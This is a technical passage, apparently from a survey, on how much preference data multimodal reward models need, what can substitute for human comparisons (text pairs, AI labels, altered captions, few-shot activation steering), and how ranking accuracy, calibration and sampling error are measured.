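Some pairs are too easy. Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer an image's own caption to the caption of a different image. The head reached 99 percent accuracy in training but did worse than the untrained backbone on Multimodal RewardBench. It could tell the captions apart by topic, length and style, without using details such as whether a motorcycle has a rider. More pairs like these would add little, because the loss on them is already close to zero.

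Other pairs train the reward model toward a different preference from the one the developer wants. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model trained mainly on one type did much worse than chance on the other. Refusing a dangerous request is the better answer in the harmlessness data, but refusals are often rated worse in the helpfulness data. Adding helpfulness comparisons would therefore strengthen the wrong preference for harmful requests. Training on both types solved much of the problem, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. Multimodal labels that conflict over detail and accuracy could cause the same problem.

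The choice of pairs can also change what a model learns without changing its overall accuracy much. Li and colleagues sorted their altered captions by how clearly CLIP, the image encoder, detected the change, then trained one head on each extreme quarter. Both heads learned from 15,000 pairs, so the number of pairs can't explain the differences between them. Across the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, one head scored 59.7 percent and the other 60.3 percent. On VL-RewardBench, the first head scored lower on hallucination (72.0 against 78.4 percent) but higher on reasoning (63.4 against 56.8 percent).

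Wrong labels increase the number of pairs needed. Suppose one type of answer is always better but a fraction e of the labels, chosen at random, is wrong. The better answers then win 1 − e of their comparisons and lose e, so their lead shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e. Random variation in the average lead falls with the square root of the number of labels. Detecting the smaller lead just as clearly therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels:

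| Labels that are wrong at random | Lead of the better answers | Comparisons needed, relative to the full lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4.0 |

Reducing labelling errors from 20 to 10 percent would reduce the number of comparisons needed by over 40 percent, so careful instructions or a review of the labels can cost less than a larger dataset. This estimate assumes that the errors are random. If annotators regularly miss a wrong colour in a long description, more labels from them will reinforce the same mistake in the reward model.

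### Choosing and weighting the data

The benefit of adding data depends on which data is added. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), a study of text preference datasets, found that the gain from more comparisons varies between datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), also about text, reports that pooling open datasets worked no better than using a smaller mixture curated by the model's developers. Pooling can add many pairs without making the labels more varied or accurate.

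Yang and colleagues applied this idea to their training set. They collected 881,265 samples and used about half, keeping 82 percent of the multimodal samples and 35 percent of the text-only ones. To stop the largest datasets from dominating, they weighted each by the square root of its size, so a dataset four times as large as another counts only twice as much. They also took extra samples from tasks that had too few, including reasoning, safety and questions about documents. This selection plausibly helped, but they don't compare it with training on all the samples.

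A developer can also keep all the data and multiply each pair's loss by a weight. Bai and colleagues tried this because they had more than twice as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness ones. Giving the harmlessness comparisons a weight of 2 or 3 produced a higher average accuracy across the two types than a weight of 1. Small models were more sensitive to the weight. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4 percent for the smallest model and by 1.5 percent for the largest. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) proposes choosing weights for individual examples in large collections. It tests the method on reward models because preference data is noisy, comes from many sources and often relies on the judgments of language models. It reports good results on human preference data.

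Training could also give more weight to pairs that most annotators agree on. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests a method that teaches a reward model how strong each preference is as well as which answer won. Its language experiments use MultiPref, a text dataset with 227 crowdworkers and four annotations per comparison. With annotator agreement as the measure of strength, the method scored 3.0 points higher than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, a test of text reward models. It matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Annotators' response time was a poor substitute for agreement.

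The method needs fewer pairs, but it may not need fewer labels. Measuring agreement requires several people to label each pair, so 70 pairs with four labels each require 280 labels. For a similar price, a developer could get one label on each of 280 different pairs, an alternative the experiment doesn't include. The two results also imply that performance improved unusually fast as data was added. If the method matched the ordinary model with 70 percent of the data and beat it by 3 points with all of it, the last 30 percent added 3 points while increasing the amount of data by only about 43 percent. Some of that gain may be due to chance. The method is most attractive to teams that already have several labels per pair.

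The quality of the answers being compared matters too. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when tested only on pairs where both answers scored highly. Good answers are harder to tell apart, and the training data contained fewer of them. To add more, they updated the models that wrote the answers about once a week and collected 22,000 more comparisons over five weeks. They also compared training on the newer and older data with the total size held fixed, to make sure that the benefit didn't come only from having more comparisons. For a multimodal policy that already avoids obvious mistakes, a few thousand comparisons of its current answers may therefore improve the reward model more than a much larger set of pairs like the motorcycle example.

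### Can theory give a number?

For a linear head on fixed features, theory gives a rate. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the error in the head's weights shrinks in proportion to

√(d / n)

where d is the number of weights and n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and a backbone with hidden states twice as long needs twice as many comparisons for the same bound. For a head with 2,048 weights, the expression is 0.37 with 15,000 pairs and 0.18 with 60,000.

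Neither value is an error in pairwise accuracy. The bound also contains a constant that depends on how large the scores can become, and it measures error only in the directions in which the training answers differ. If no training pair contrasts a right colour with a wrong one, the head can't learn the value of a correct colour, however many pairs it is trained on. The proof assumes that some linear head would reproduce people's preferences exactly and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

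When those assumptions fail, some error remains no matter how large the dataset is. Li and colleagues show that, with a fixed penalty on large weights, the training problem for a head on a frozen backbone has a single solution, which depends on the kind of pairs used for training. More pairs from one source bring the head closer to that source's solution, even if training on pairs from a different source would have ranked real answers better. This fits their finding that quadrupling the pairs had little effect.

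The formula is even less useful for an adapter. For a rank-64 adapter with 160 million weights and 10,000 comparisons, √(d / n) would be about 126, which implies that the model could hardly learn anything. Yet Sun and colleagues trained a useful reward model with 10,000 comparisons and an adapter of the same rank. An adapter has far fewer independent things to learn than it has weights, because pretraining has already organised the backbone's features. Nobody can work out that smaller number from the architecture. The proof also requires the features that reach the head to stay fixed, and the adapter changes them.

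### Estimating the need for a particular project

Developers can use the comparisons they already have to measure how much adding data improves accuracy. They train the same reward model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the training data, then test each version on the same held-out pairs.

The held-out pairs have to be chosen before the training sets. All pairs from one question should go on the same side of the split, along with pairs from any other questions about the same picture. Otherwise the larger training sets would contain more near-copies of the test pairs, and the accuracy curve would look too steep. The test also has to be large enough to detect a gain of one or two points. At 70 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 1.4 points with 1,000 pairs and about 0.6 with 5,500, the number Nakano and colleagues set aside.

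The smaller training sets should be random samples of questions, each contained in the next larger one. Random sampling keeps the mixture of sources the same, which avoids the uncertainty about Yang and colleagues' 73,000 samples. The developer should choose the number of epochs separately for each size, because a number that suits the full dataset may overfit or undertrain on an eighth of it. Repeating the runs with different random samples shows how much of the difference is due to chance, which matters most at the small sizes.

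Bai and colleagues needed only one training run instead of four. They went through the data once at a constant learning rate, so the accuracy partway through the run also estimated the result of training on only that much data. This doesn't work if the model goes through the data several times, because the effect of more data then can't be separated from the effect of repetition.

Suppose that a team with 10,000 comparisons gets these results, which are invented for illustration:

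| Training comparisons | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,250 | 62.0% |
| 2,500 | 64.1% |
| 5,000 | 65.7% |
| 10,000 | 67.4% |

Accuracy rises by roughly 1.8 percentage points each time the number of comparisons doubles. If that trend continues, accuracy would reach about 69.2 percent with 20,000 comparisons. At 30 cents per label, the price Sun and colleagues paid, the extra 10,000 labels would cost $3,000, or about $1,700 per percentage point. The next doubling would cost $6,000 for at most the same gain, or about $3,400 or more per percentage point. The forecast is reasonable for one doubling but becomes less reliable with each further one.

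The team should also draw a separate curve for each type of question. Yang and colleagues reported an average gain of 6.4 points, but scores rose by 20 points on one test and not at all on another. If accuracy is still rising on questions about counting objects but has levelled off on general questions, buying 5,000 counting comparisons makes more sense than doubling the whole dataset.

A flat curve has several possible causes, and the model's accuracy on its training pairs can help to separate them. If the model ranks its training pairs no better than the held-out ones, the adapter or backbone may be too limited, or the labels too inconsistent. If it ranks the training pairs almost perfectly, the pairs may be too easy or too similar to one another. In both cases, the team can spend a small part of the budget on a trial, such as 1,000 comparisons of a new type or second opinions on 1,000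 existing pairs, and retrain. It can then use whichever form raised held-out accuracy most per dollar for the next doubling.

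## What can replace human comparisons of multimodal answers?

A team that can't afford more human comparisons of answers about images and video has several substitutes, though all of them still rely on people in some way. It can reuse comparisons of text-only answers, have an AI model label the pairs, or pair a good description with a copy that contains a deliberate error. It can also skip most of the training and adjust a pretrained model with about a hundred labelled examples.

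### Preferences learned from text

Much of what people want from an answer has little to do with pictures. They want it to address the question, reason correctly and refuse dangerous requests, and a reward model can learn these preferences from text. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *RoVRM*, trained a reward model built on LLaVA-1.5-7B in three phases:

- First it learned from text-only comparisons in UltraFeedback, a collection of more than 340,000 pairs.
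- Then it learned from comparisons of answers about images, with a written caption in place of each image.
- Finally it learned from comparisons with the actual images, from the 83,000 pairs in RLAIF-V.

The middle phase introduces the new task before the new kind of input. For the motorcycle pair, the model would first rank the two answers using a caption describing a parked motorcycle, and later using the photograph. GPT-4o-mini wrote captions for the images that had no human-written one.

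Training on some text comparisons teaches the model preferences that conflict with those in the image data, so Wang and colleagues selected which ones to use. For each pair, they calculated the gradient of the loss, which shows how training on that pair would change the model's weights. Pairs with similar gradients have similar effects on training. They then measured how far each text pair's gradient was from those of pairs in the next phase, and kept the closest pairs. They measured this with optimal transport, a method that finds the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. They worked backwards, using the image pairs to choose caption pairs, then the chosen caption pairs to choose text pairs. They settled on 10,000 caption pairs and 20,000 text pairs, which worked better than 40,000 text pairs.

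To test the result, they had each reward model choose the best of eight answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. GPT-4 graded the chosen answers.

| Reward model used for the choice | LLaVA-Bench score | MMHal-Bench answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 55.0% |
| Trained on image pairs only | 73.6 | 47.9% |
| Three phases, text and caption pairs chosen at random | 77.2 | 43.8% |
| Three phases, pairs chosen by optimal transport | 82.0 | 40.6% |

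Using all the text and caption pairs gave 80.6 on LLaVA-Bench, so selection mainly lets a much smaller training set do at least as well. The score fell to 71.3 without the text phase and to 78.0 without the caption phase. Two people also compared the answers chosen by RoVRM with those chosen by the image-only model on two sets of questions. They preferred RoVRM's choice 60 times and the image-only model's 35 times, with 64 ties.

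After the text training, 5,000 image pairs gave results comparable to the image-only model trained on 83,000. With no image pairs, the reward model still improved the policy, but less, especially in reinforcement learning. Because the RLAIF-V labels are AI-generated, the experiment doesn't show that text could replace human image labels as easily.

*MSRL* uses reinforcement learning to train a generative judge in the same order of text, captions and images. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone, the judge averaged 75.9 percent over the three categories of VL-RewardBench and 80.5 percent on Multimodal RewardBench. A judge trained only on the multimodal comparisons scored 66.6 and 76.2 percent. An extra step after the caption stage helps the judge move from captions to pictures. The judge writes several explanations for each comparison, and a program discards those whose verdict differs from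 the majority. The judge then trains on the most confident remaining explanation, learning to write both the caption and the explanation when it has only the picture.

Removing the text stage lowered the VL-RewardBench average from 75.9 to 68.8, a larger drop than removing any other stage caused. That version also skipped some initial training on 40,000 worked examples, so the missing comparisons may not explain the whole drop. Removing the final stage, which uses the actual images, lowered the average to 72.6. But the caption stage uses preference labels for answers about images, so this version still depended on multimodal labels.

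The gains were uneven. On VL-RewardBench, accuracy rose by 18.2 points on general questions, 6.0 on reasoning and only 3.7 on hallucination. On Multimodal RewardBench, accuracy rose from 84.3 to 96.4 percent on safety, but only from 87.3 to 88.6 percent on visual question answering.

In the BaseReward experiments, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a separate reward model on each of 11 datasets. The models trained on four of the text-only datasets scored 57.6 to 62.6 percent on hallucination in VL-RewardBench. The model trained on R1-Reward's multimodal data scored 78.4, and the one trained on RLAIF-V scored 92.4, although that dataset's overlap with the test probably inflates the score. On Multimodal RewardBench, the same four text models averaged 68.5 to 71.4, slightly above the R1-Reward model's 67.9. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the safety and maths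 content of the text data. Their figures support this for safety, where the text models scored 60.2 to 94.7 and the R1-Reward model scored 38.2, but in maths the R1-Reward model scored higher than all four.

Text comparisons can teach a model to value accuracy, but not to check the colour of a fence in a photograph. The choice of text matters more than the amount. A model trained on SHP's 348,000 pairs ranked 35.9 percent of VL-RewardBench correctly, while one trained on Tulu-3's 65,000 pairs ranked 55.1 percent correctly. Training on the 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the largest score differences worked about as well as training on 300,000 pairs, with averages of 71.5 and 71.7 over three multimodal tests. BaseReward's final training set contained 2.8 million pairs from four text-only datasets and three multimodal ones.

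### Labels from AI models

To get labels that do depend on the image, developers can use a vision-language model to judge the answers. The VLFeedback labels came from proprietary models that evaluated several answers together. RLAIF-V uses open models and a divide-and-conquer method, which splits an answer into separate claims, checks each against the picture and combines the results. A single claim, such as whether a motorcycle has a rider, is easier to check than a whole description. For questions with a known answer, a program can label the response with the correct final answer as preferred, but this may reward a response that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

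Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, point out that a model that can't answer a question itself can't reliably tell which answer is right. They built their own pairs in five steps to reduce this problem, along with position bias and the risk that the reward model learns a stronger model's style:

1. They took questions about images from existing training sets that include a reference answer.
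2. For each question, they picked one of six vision-language models at random and had it write all the candidate answers, so that good and bad answers would have a similar style.
3. GPT-5.2 scored the candidates together, with the reference answer available. It rated each one from 0 to 10 on six criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and the overall score was a weighted average.
4. If all the candidates were poor, a proprietary model wrote a better one with the help of the reference answer. If all were good, the original model answered again from a version of the image with added noise, to produce a worse one.
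5. GPT-5.2 scored each candidate again on its own, and a pair entered the dataset only if both rounds of scoring put the answers in the same order.

Suppose two answers score 8.1 and 7.9 together but 7.6 and 7.8 separately. Their ranking has changed, so the procedure drops the pair. This removes labels that depend on position, but it probably also removes many close comparisons. The fourth step brings back some of the style problem, because the better answer comes from a different and usually stronger model than the others. Choosing that model at random makes its style harder to learn but doesn't remove the difference.

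This procedure produced 337,000 pairs. Another 133,000 still relied on human judgment, because they were converted automatically from people's choices between generated images. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave the reward model both images and the original text prompt, with "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and the reverse as the two candidate answers. The answers have the same length and almost the same words, so the model has to use the images to rank them.

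They trained a first reward model on these 470,000 pairs and then used it to clean five public datasets. Several reward models voted on each pair, and among the labels that the vote contradicted, the team reversed the half with the strongest opposition. They then checked every pair with the new reward model. They kept the pairs where its preference matched the label and had several vision-language models judge the rest with the answers in both orders. The team used the majority verdict as the label and dropped ties. After training the reward model on the enlarged dataset, they used the improved model to check all the data again and then did another round of training.

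The final model, trained on 929,000 pairs, averaged 80.5 percent over three tests, compared with 75.2 for BaseReward, which was trained on about three times as many. Its default backbone, Qwen3-VL-8B, is newer than BaseReward's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so cleaner data may not explain the whole gain. Cleaning by agreement also misses errors that a label and the reward model share, because those pairs pass without further checks. Two of the five datasets, MM-RLHF and WildVision, contain human choices, so the procedure can also override the choice of a person who noticed something the models missed.

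### Captions with one fact changed

Li and colleagues built comparison pairs without asking a model for labels. A program damaged captions of web images, and they assumed that each original was better than its damaged copy. In the caption about two brown horses beside a red fence, the program changes "red" to "blue" without using the picture. Because it only edits text, the program can build 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

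Their set of 15,000 pairs mixes five kinds of change:

| Change to the caption | Share of pairs | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one colour, number, size or spatial word | 50% | 1.00 |
| Replace all the words of these kinds | 15% | 1.00 |
| Continue the opening with the end of another caption | 17% | 0.82 |
| Reorder the sentences and drop about 30% of them | 10% | 0.69 |
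| Use the caption of another image | 8% | 1.10 |

The simplest change, replacing a single word, may be enough. A head trained only on these replacements scored 70.9 percent on VL-RewardBench, compared with 67.9 percent for one trained on the mixture. Changing every suitable word, 13.6 on average, made the training pairs much easier to rank but left test accuracy about the same.

In a group of eight pairs, the training loss compares every original caption with all eight altered captions, each scored with its own image, which gives 64 comparisons. Most of these comparisons are between captions of different images, so the ideal solution has one free constant shared by all prompts. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss leaves a separate constant for each prompt.

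#### Why captions from other images fail

Another image's caption also costs nothing to obtain, but a model can usually reject it from the topic alone.

Li and colleagues show this with a simplified calculation. When the rejected captions come from other images, the ideal score is, up to a constant,

log [probability of the caption for this image / probability of the caption in the whole collection]

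Suppose every caption of this photograph mentions horses, but only one in 200 captions in the collection does. Suppose also that 90 percent of captions get the colours right, whatever their topic. For a horse caption with the right colours, the ratio is 0.9 / (0.9/200) = 200. For one with the wrong colours, it is 0.1 / (0.1/200), which is also 200. Both captions score log 200, or 5.3, so the score does not favour the accurate one.

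Now suppose that each rejected caption is a copy of the original that changes a right colour to a wrong one, or a wrong colour to a right one. The original is right in 90 percent of pairs, so the accurate caption should ideally score log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 higher than the other. Training therefore works even if some original captions are wrong, as long as most are right.

The experiments support this, although the evidence is not very strong. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model using captions from other images, it scored 55.9 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, just below its 56.3 percent before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with altered captions gave 58.2 percent. Much of that gap may come from the safety category, where answer length affects the results. They also tried both methods on generated images. To make the altered pairs, they changed a word in the prompt and generated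 both versions from the same random starting point. Training on these pairs raised agreement with the labels of a text-to-image test to 56.0 percent. Training with unrelated images gave 52.7 percent, no better than always choosing the more common label.

#### Does the model learn to detect errors or edits?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues object that reward models trained on inserted errors learn the patterns that distinguish edited answers from originals, and so generalise poorly. Li and colleagues ran a similar test. Their scorers scored an original caption higher than a copy with one error at least 93 percent of the time. When an edit kept the caption true, the 2-billion-parameter scorer scored the original higher 51 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if it detects errors and ignores harmless edits. The 8-billion-parameter scorer did so 29 percent of the time, so it had some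 bias towards the edited version.

Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer human captions to model-written captions of the same images. It scored 36 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. The head had apparently learned a shortcut, recognising human writing, which doesn't help when models wrote both answers. Changing one word of a caption avoids this problem because the rest stays the same.

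#### How altered captions compare with machine labels

With 15,000 training pairs and a frozen 2-billion-parameter backbone, heads trained on altered captions scored 57.4 to 58.4 percent on the five most informative categories of Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 54.4 percent for heads trained on RLAIF-V. On the part of VL-RewardBench that doesn't overlap with RLAIF-V, training on single-word replacements gave 74.7 percent and training on RLAIF-V gave 67.2 percent. The captions are about 2.4 times as long as the RLAIF-V answers, so the heads trained on them processed more text.

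The advantage may depend on freezing the backbone. With full fine-tuning on RLAIF-V, the model reached 61.3 percent on the five categories, better than either frozen version. Li and colleagues' results for full fine-tuning on altered captions are inconsistent. The captions did better than RLAIF-V early in training on a subset of the test, but in an earlier series of runs they reached only 58.2 percent, far below the 68.6 percent that full fine-tuning on RLAIF-V reached on the whole test.

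The best-known result comes from a linear head on the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 72.4 percent on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8 for GPT-4o. The category scores for GPT-4o are published results that Li and colleagues and the BaseReward paper quote:

| Test | Linear head on Qwen3-VL-32B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, all pairs | 72.4 | 65.8 |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 81.0 | 67.6 |
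| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 66.3 | 70.5 |
| VL-RewardBench, general | 47.5 | 49.1 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, general correctness | 72.6 | 62.6 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, general preference | 63.6 | 69.0 |

The head's lead over GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench comes entirely from hallucination, which accounts for 749 of the benchmark's 1,247 pairs. With each category weighted equally, the head scored 64.9. GPT-4o is also an old model. *MSRL* reports an equally weighted score of 73.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, although that model's 78.9 on hallucination is still below the head's 81.0. Training on altered captions seems to help mainly with checking facts against pictures.

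The backbone could already judge well without this training. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, a test that includes generated images, Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 64.6 percent when it wrote out its judgments. The linear head is faster but averaged 59.9 percent.

People still contributed to this method. They wrote the original captions, and Li and colleagues used Multimodal RewardBench's labels to choose which backbone layers the head would use.

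### A handful of labelled examples

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses at most 130 labelled examples in its standard setup and changes none of the model's weights. At the 30 cents per label that Sun and colleagues paid, 130 labels would cost $39.

The method changes the model's internal values while it judges an answer. Each attention layer contains many attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between tokens and are unrelated to the reward head. The developer turns the labelled examples into questions about whether an answer meets a criterion, then records each attention head's output at the last token and averages it over the examples. A 600-step search then selects a set of heads for which these averages are most useful. When the model judges a new answer, the stored averages replace the outputs of those heads. The score is the probability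 that the model says "Yes" when asked whether the answer meets the criterion.

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) reports that this raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy on RewardBench, the text-only test, from 57.9 to 68.8 percent. On Multimodal RewardBench, accuracy rose only from 48.0 to 53.8 percent, and all of the gain came from safety, which rose from 4.9 to 81.6 percent. Coding accuracy fell by 7 points, and accuracy in the other five categories fell slightly or stayed about level. Scores on this test may be low for reasons unrelated to the method, because GPT-4o scored 55.4 percent in the same experiments but 71.5 percent in the benchmark's own paper.

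The safety result suggests that the model could already apply the right criterion and needed the examples only to learn which one it was. The examples didn't make it better at checking answers against images. The method is therefore best suited to correcting a specific, known fault. The paper tests this use with PreferenceHack, which gives the reward model 80 examples of a bias, such as a preference for long answers, and then tests it on 920 more pairs. The paper reports that the method outperformed GPT-4o on this test.

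### What do human labels still supply?

Human comparisons record people's taste, which a reward model can't learn from pairs made by a program that only changes facts. An altered caption usually has the same tone and level of detail as the original, so the pair doesn't show how much detail people want. The Multimodal RewardBench results in the table above are consistent with this, since the linear head was 10 points ahead of GPT-4o at ranking answers by correctness but 5 points behind at ranking them by preference. A model used as a judge can label pairs by taste, but the labels reflect the model's preferences, and they have to be compared with people's choices to find out how closely the two agree.

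Safety also depends on people deciding what a model should refuse. The BaseReward results suggest that many of these decisions carry over from text comparisons. But some requests are dangerous only because of the picture. "How do I make this work?" is harmless beside a photograph of a bicycle pump but may be dangerous beside one of a homemade weapon, and text-only data has no such pairs. Li and colleagues say that their method doesn't establish safety or fairness.

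The case for human labels is strongest in testing. If GPT-5.2 labelled both the training pairs and the test pairs, a reward model that copied its mistakes would get a high score. A team that can afford only 1,000 human comparisons should therefore probably use them as a test and train on substitutes. The team also needs separate labelled pairs for choosing layers and other settings. Li and colleagues use Multimodal RewardBench for this.

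## How is ranking accuracy calculated, and how precise is it?

Developers measure ranking accuracy by running the reward model on preference pairs it did not train on and counting how often it ranks the answers as people did. The resulting percentage depends on the rules for counting and on which pairs happen to be in the test, so two models a few points apart may be equally good.

### The metrics and their chance levels

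Pairwise accuracy, the most common metric, only records which answer has the higher score. The motorcycle pair counts as correct with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, and it would count just as much with a lead of 0.01. Other metrics suit tests that have several categories of question or more than two answers to each prompt:

| Metric | Calculation | Result of random scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Correctly ranked pairs / all pairs | 50% |
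| Macro accuracy | Mean of the pairwise accuracies in each category | 50% |
| Acc+ | Prompts with every pair ranked correctly / all prompts | 50% with two answers, 17% with three, 4% with four |
| Best-of-N accuracy | Prompts where people's first choice has the highest score / all prompts | 1/N, or 25% with four answers |
| Kendall's tau | (Correctly ranked pairs − wrongly ranked pairs) / all pairs | 0, on a scale from −1 to 1 |

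*MM-RLHF* introduces Acc+, the share of prompts for which a model ranks every pair of answers correctly. It emphasizes close rankings because the model has to get the hardest pair right as well as the easy ones. The two-layer SiLU head that Zhang and colleagues tested ranked 92.9 percent of pairs correctly on the *MM-RLHF* test, but its Acc+ was 80.4 percent. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so random scores rank all six pairs correctly for an average of one prompt in 24. Guessing each pair separately would do so for one in 64.

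Suppose people rank four answers A, B, C and D, from best to worst. The table shows how the metrics treat five possible rankings by a reward model:

| Model's ranking | Pairs correct | Kendall's tau | Best of four correct? | Counts for Acc+? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| A, B, D, C | 5 of 6 | 0.67 | Yes | No |
| B, A, C, D | 5 of 6 | 0.67 | No | No |
| A, D, C, B | 3 of 6 | 0.00 | Yes | No |
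| D, C, B, A | 0 of 6 | −1.00 | No | No |

Swapping the top two answers lowers pairwise accuracy as much as swapping the bottom two, but only the swap at the top changes which answer a user would see in best-of-N selection. Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy can therefore rank models differently. On the four-answer video test that Yang and colleagues built, Skywork-VL Reward scored higher than InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward on pairwise accuracy (74.4 percent against 74.0) but lower on best-of-four accuracy (46.7 against 48.7). Both gaps could be due to chance.

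Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so it adds no information. Yang and colleagues' model ranked 77.4 percent of pairs correctly, which implies a tau of 0.55, the value they report. R1-Reward ranked 68.4 percent correctly, which implies 0.37, but its reported tau is 0.50. Ties probably explain the difference, because a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can give all three answers the same number of wins. Some versions of tau adjust for ties, while strict pairwise accuracy counts them as errors.

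### Rules for ties and answer order

Scalar reward models can also produce exact ties, partly because they often compute in a 16-bit number format. In the common bfloat16 format, neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart, so scores of 6.21 and 6.22 round to the same value. Li and colleagues count a tie as half a correct pair, the average credit for guessing. If ties counted as errors, a model that gave every answer the same score would get 0 percent instead of 50.

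Best-of-N accuracy needs a similar rule. Many programs return the first answer in the list when several share the highest score. If the test file always lists the preferred answer first, a model that gives every answer the same score will appear 100 percent accurate. Shuffling the answers or splitting the credit among the tied ones prevents this. When two answers tie in human preference, neither ranking is correct. Tests usually leave out such pairs, so their results apply only to pairs in which people preferred one answer.

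For generative judges, the test also needs a rule for the order of the answers. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) runs each comparison five times with the answers in random order and takes the majority verdict. Another option is to run each order once and either average the two results or count a pair as correct only if the judge is right both times.

The rule for combining verdicts from the two answer orders can change measured accuracy considerably. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict in both orders for 70 of 100 pairs and is right on 56 of those 70. On the other 30, it picks whichever answer comes first, so it is right in one of the two orders. Averaging the two orders gives 71 percent accuracy, while requiring both verdicts to be right gives 56 percent. Coin tosses would score 50 percent under the first rule and 25 percent under the second. A model that scores each answer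 separately gets the same accuracy under both rules.

Majority voting also makes a judge's usual verdict more likely to be the final one. If five independent runs are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 68 percent of the time, but if each is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 32 percent of the time. This may be why Li, Wei and colleagues found that extra computation at test time helped larger models but could make smaller ones worse. They had selected many of their pairs because small models consistently misjudged them, and several small models scored well below 50 percent.

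### Overall and macro accuracy

When a test has categories of different sizes, overall accuracy gives every pair equal weight and macro accuracy gives every category equal weight. The linear head that Li and colleagues trained on a 32-billion-parameter backbone shows how far apart the two can be on VL-RewardBench:

| Category | Pairs | Accuracy | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 181 | 47.5% | 86 |
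| Hallucination | 749 | 81.0% | 607 |
| Reasoning | 317 | 66.3% | 210 |
| All | 1,247 | 72.4% | 903 |

Overall accuracy is 903/1,247, or 72.4 percent. Macro accuracy is (47.5 + 81.0 + 66.3)/3, or 64.9 percent. Overall accuracy is higher because hallucination, the head's best category, makes up 60 percent of the pairs but only a third of the macro average. Li, Wei and colleagues recommend macro accuracy for their test because of this imbalance.

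Macro accuracy is less precise than overall accuracy. Each general pair affects the macro result about four times as much as each hallucination pair, so the result depends heavily on the smallest category. Using the sampling formula below, the 95 percent margin of error is about 3.1 points for macro accuracy and 2.5 for overall accuracy.

A developer who knows what users ask can choose better weights than either metric provides. If 70 percent of an application's prompts were general, 20 percent tested for hallucination and 10 percent needed reasoning, the expected accuracy would be 0.7 × 47.5 + 0.2 × 81.0 + 0.1 × 66.3, or 56.1 percent. Comparisons between papers also have to use the same metric, because switching metrics could make this head appear to gain or lose 7.5 points without any change in its scores.

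### Is a predicted 70 percent really 70 percent?

A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula match how often people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Among pairs where the formula gives that answer a 70 percent chance of being preferred, people should prefer it about 70 percent of the time.

To check this, developers group test pairs by predicted probability and compare each group's prediction with its accuracy. These results are invented for illustration:

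| Predicted probability | Pairs | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 300 | 54% | 1 point |
| 70% | 300 | 64% | 6 points |
| 90% | 400 | 78% | 12 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs. Here it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 12, or 6.9 points. The model is overconfident, which is common after training for too long. Multiplying every score by 0.6 would change the predictions to about 53, 62 and 79 percent and reduce the error to about 1 point. This wouldn't change any rankings, so accuracy would stay the same. The developer should choose the multiplier using separate data, since a value fitted to the test pairs would make calibration look better than it is.

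A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that predicts 50 percent for every pair is perfectly calibrated but can't rank anything. Calibration matters when a developer uses the size of the score difference, for example to send uncertain pairs to a human annotator.

### How large is the sampling error?

A test contains only some of the pairs that its builders could have collected, and a different selection would give a slightly different accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set. For an accuracy a measured on n independent pairs, the standard error and the 95 percent interval are

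standard error = √(a(1 − a) / n)

interval = a ± 1.96 × standard error

At 80 percent accuracy on 170 pairs, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 170), or 3.1 points, so the interval runs from about 74 to 86 percent. At 70 percent on 1,247 pairs, the standard error is 1.3 points and the margin is 2.5 points on either side. The table gives this margin, in percentage points, for other cases:

| Test pairs | 60% accuracy | 70% accuracy | 80% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
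|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,247 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 4,711 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

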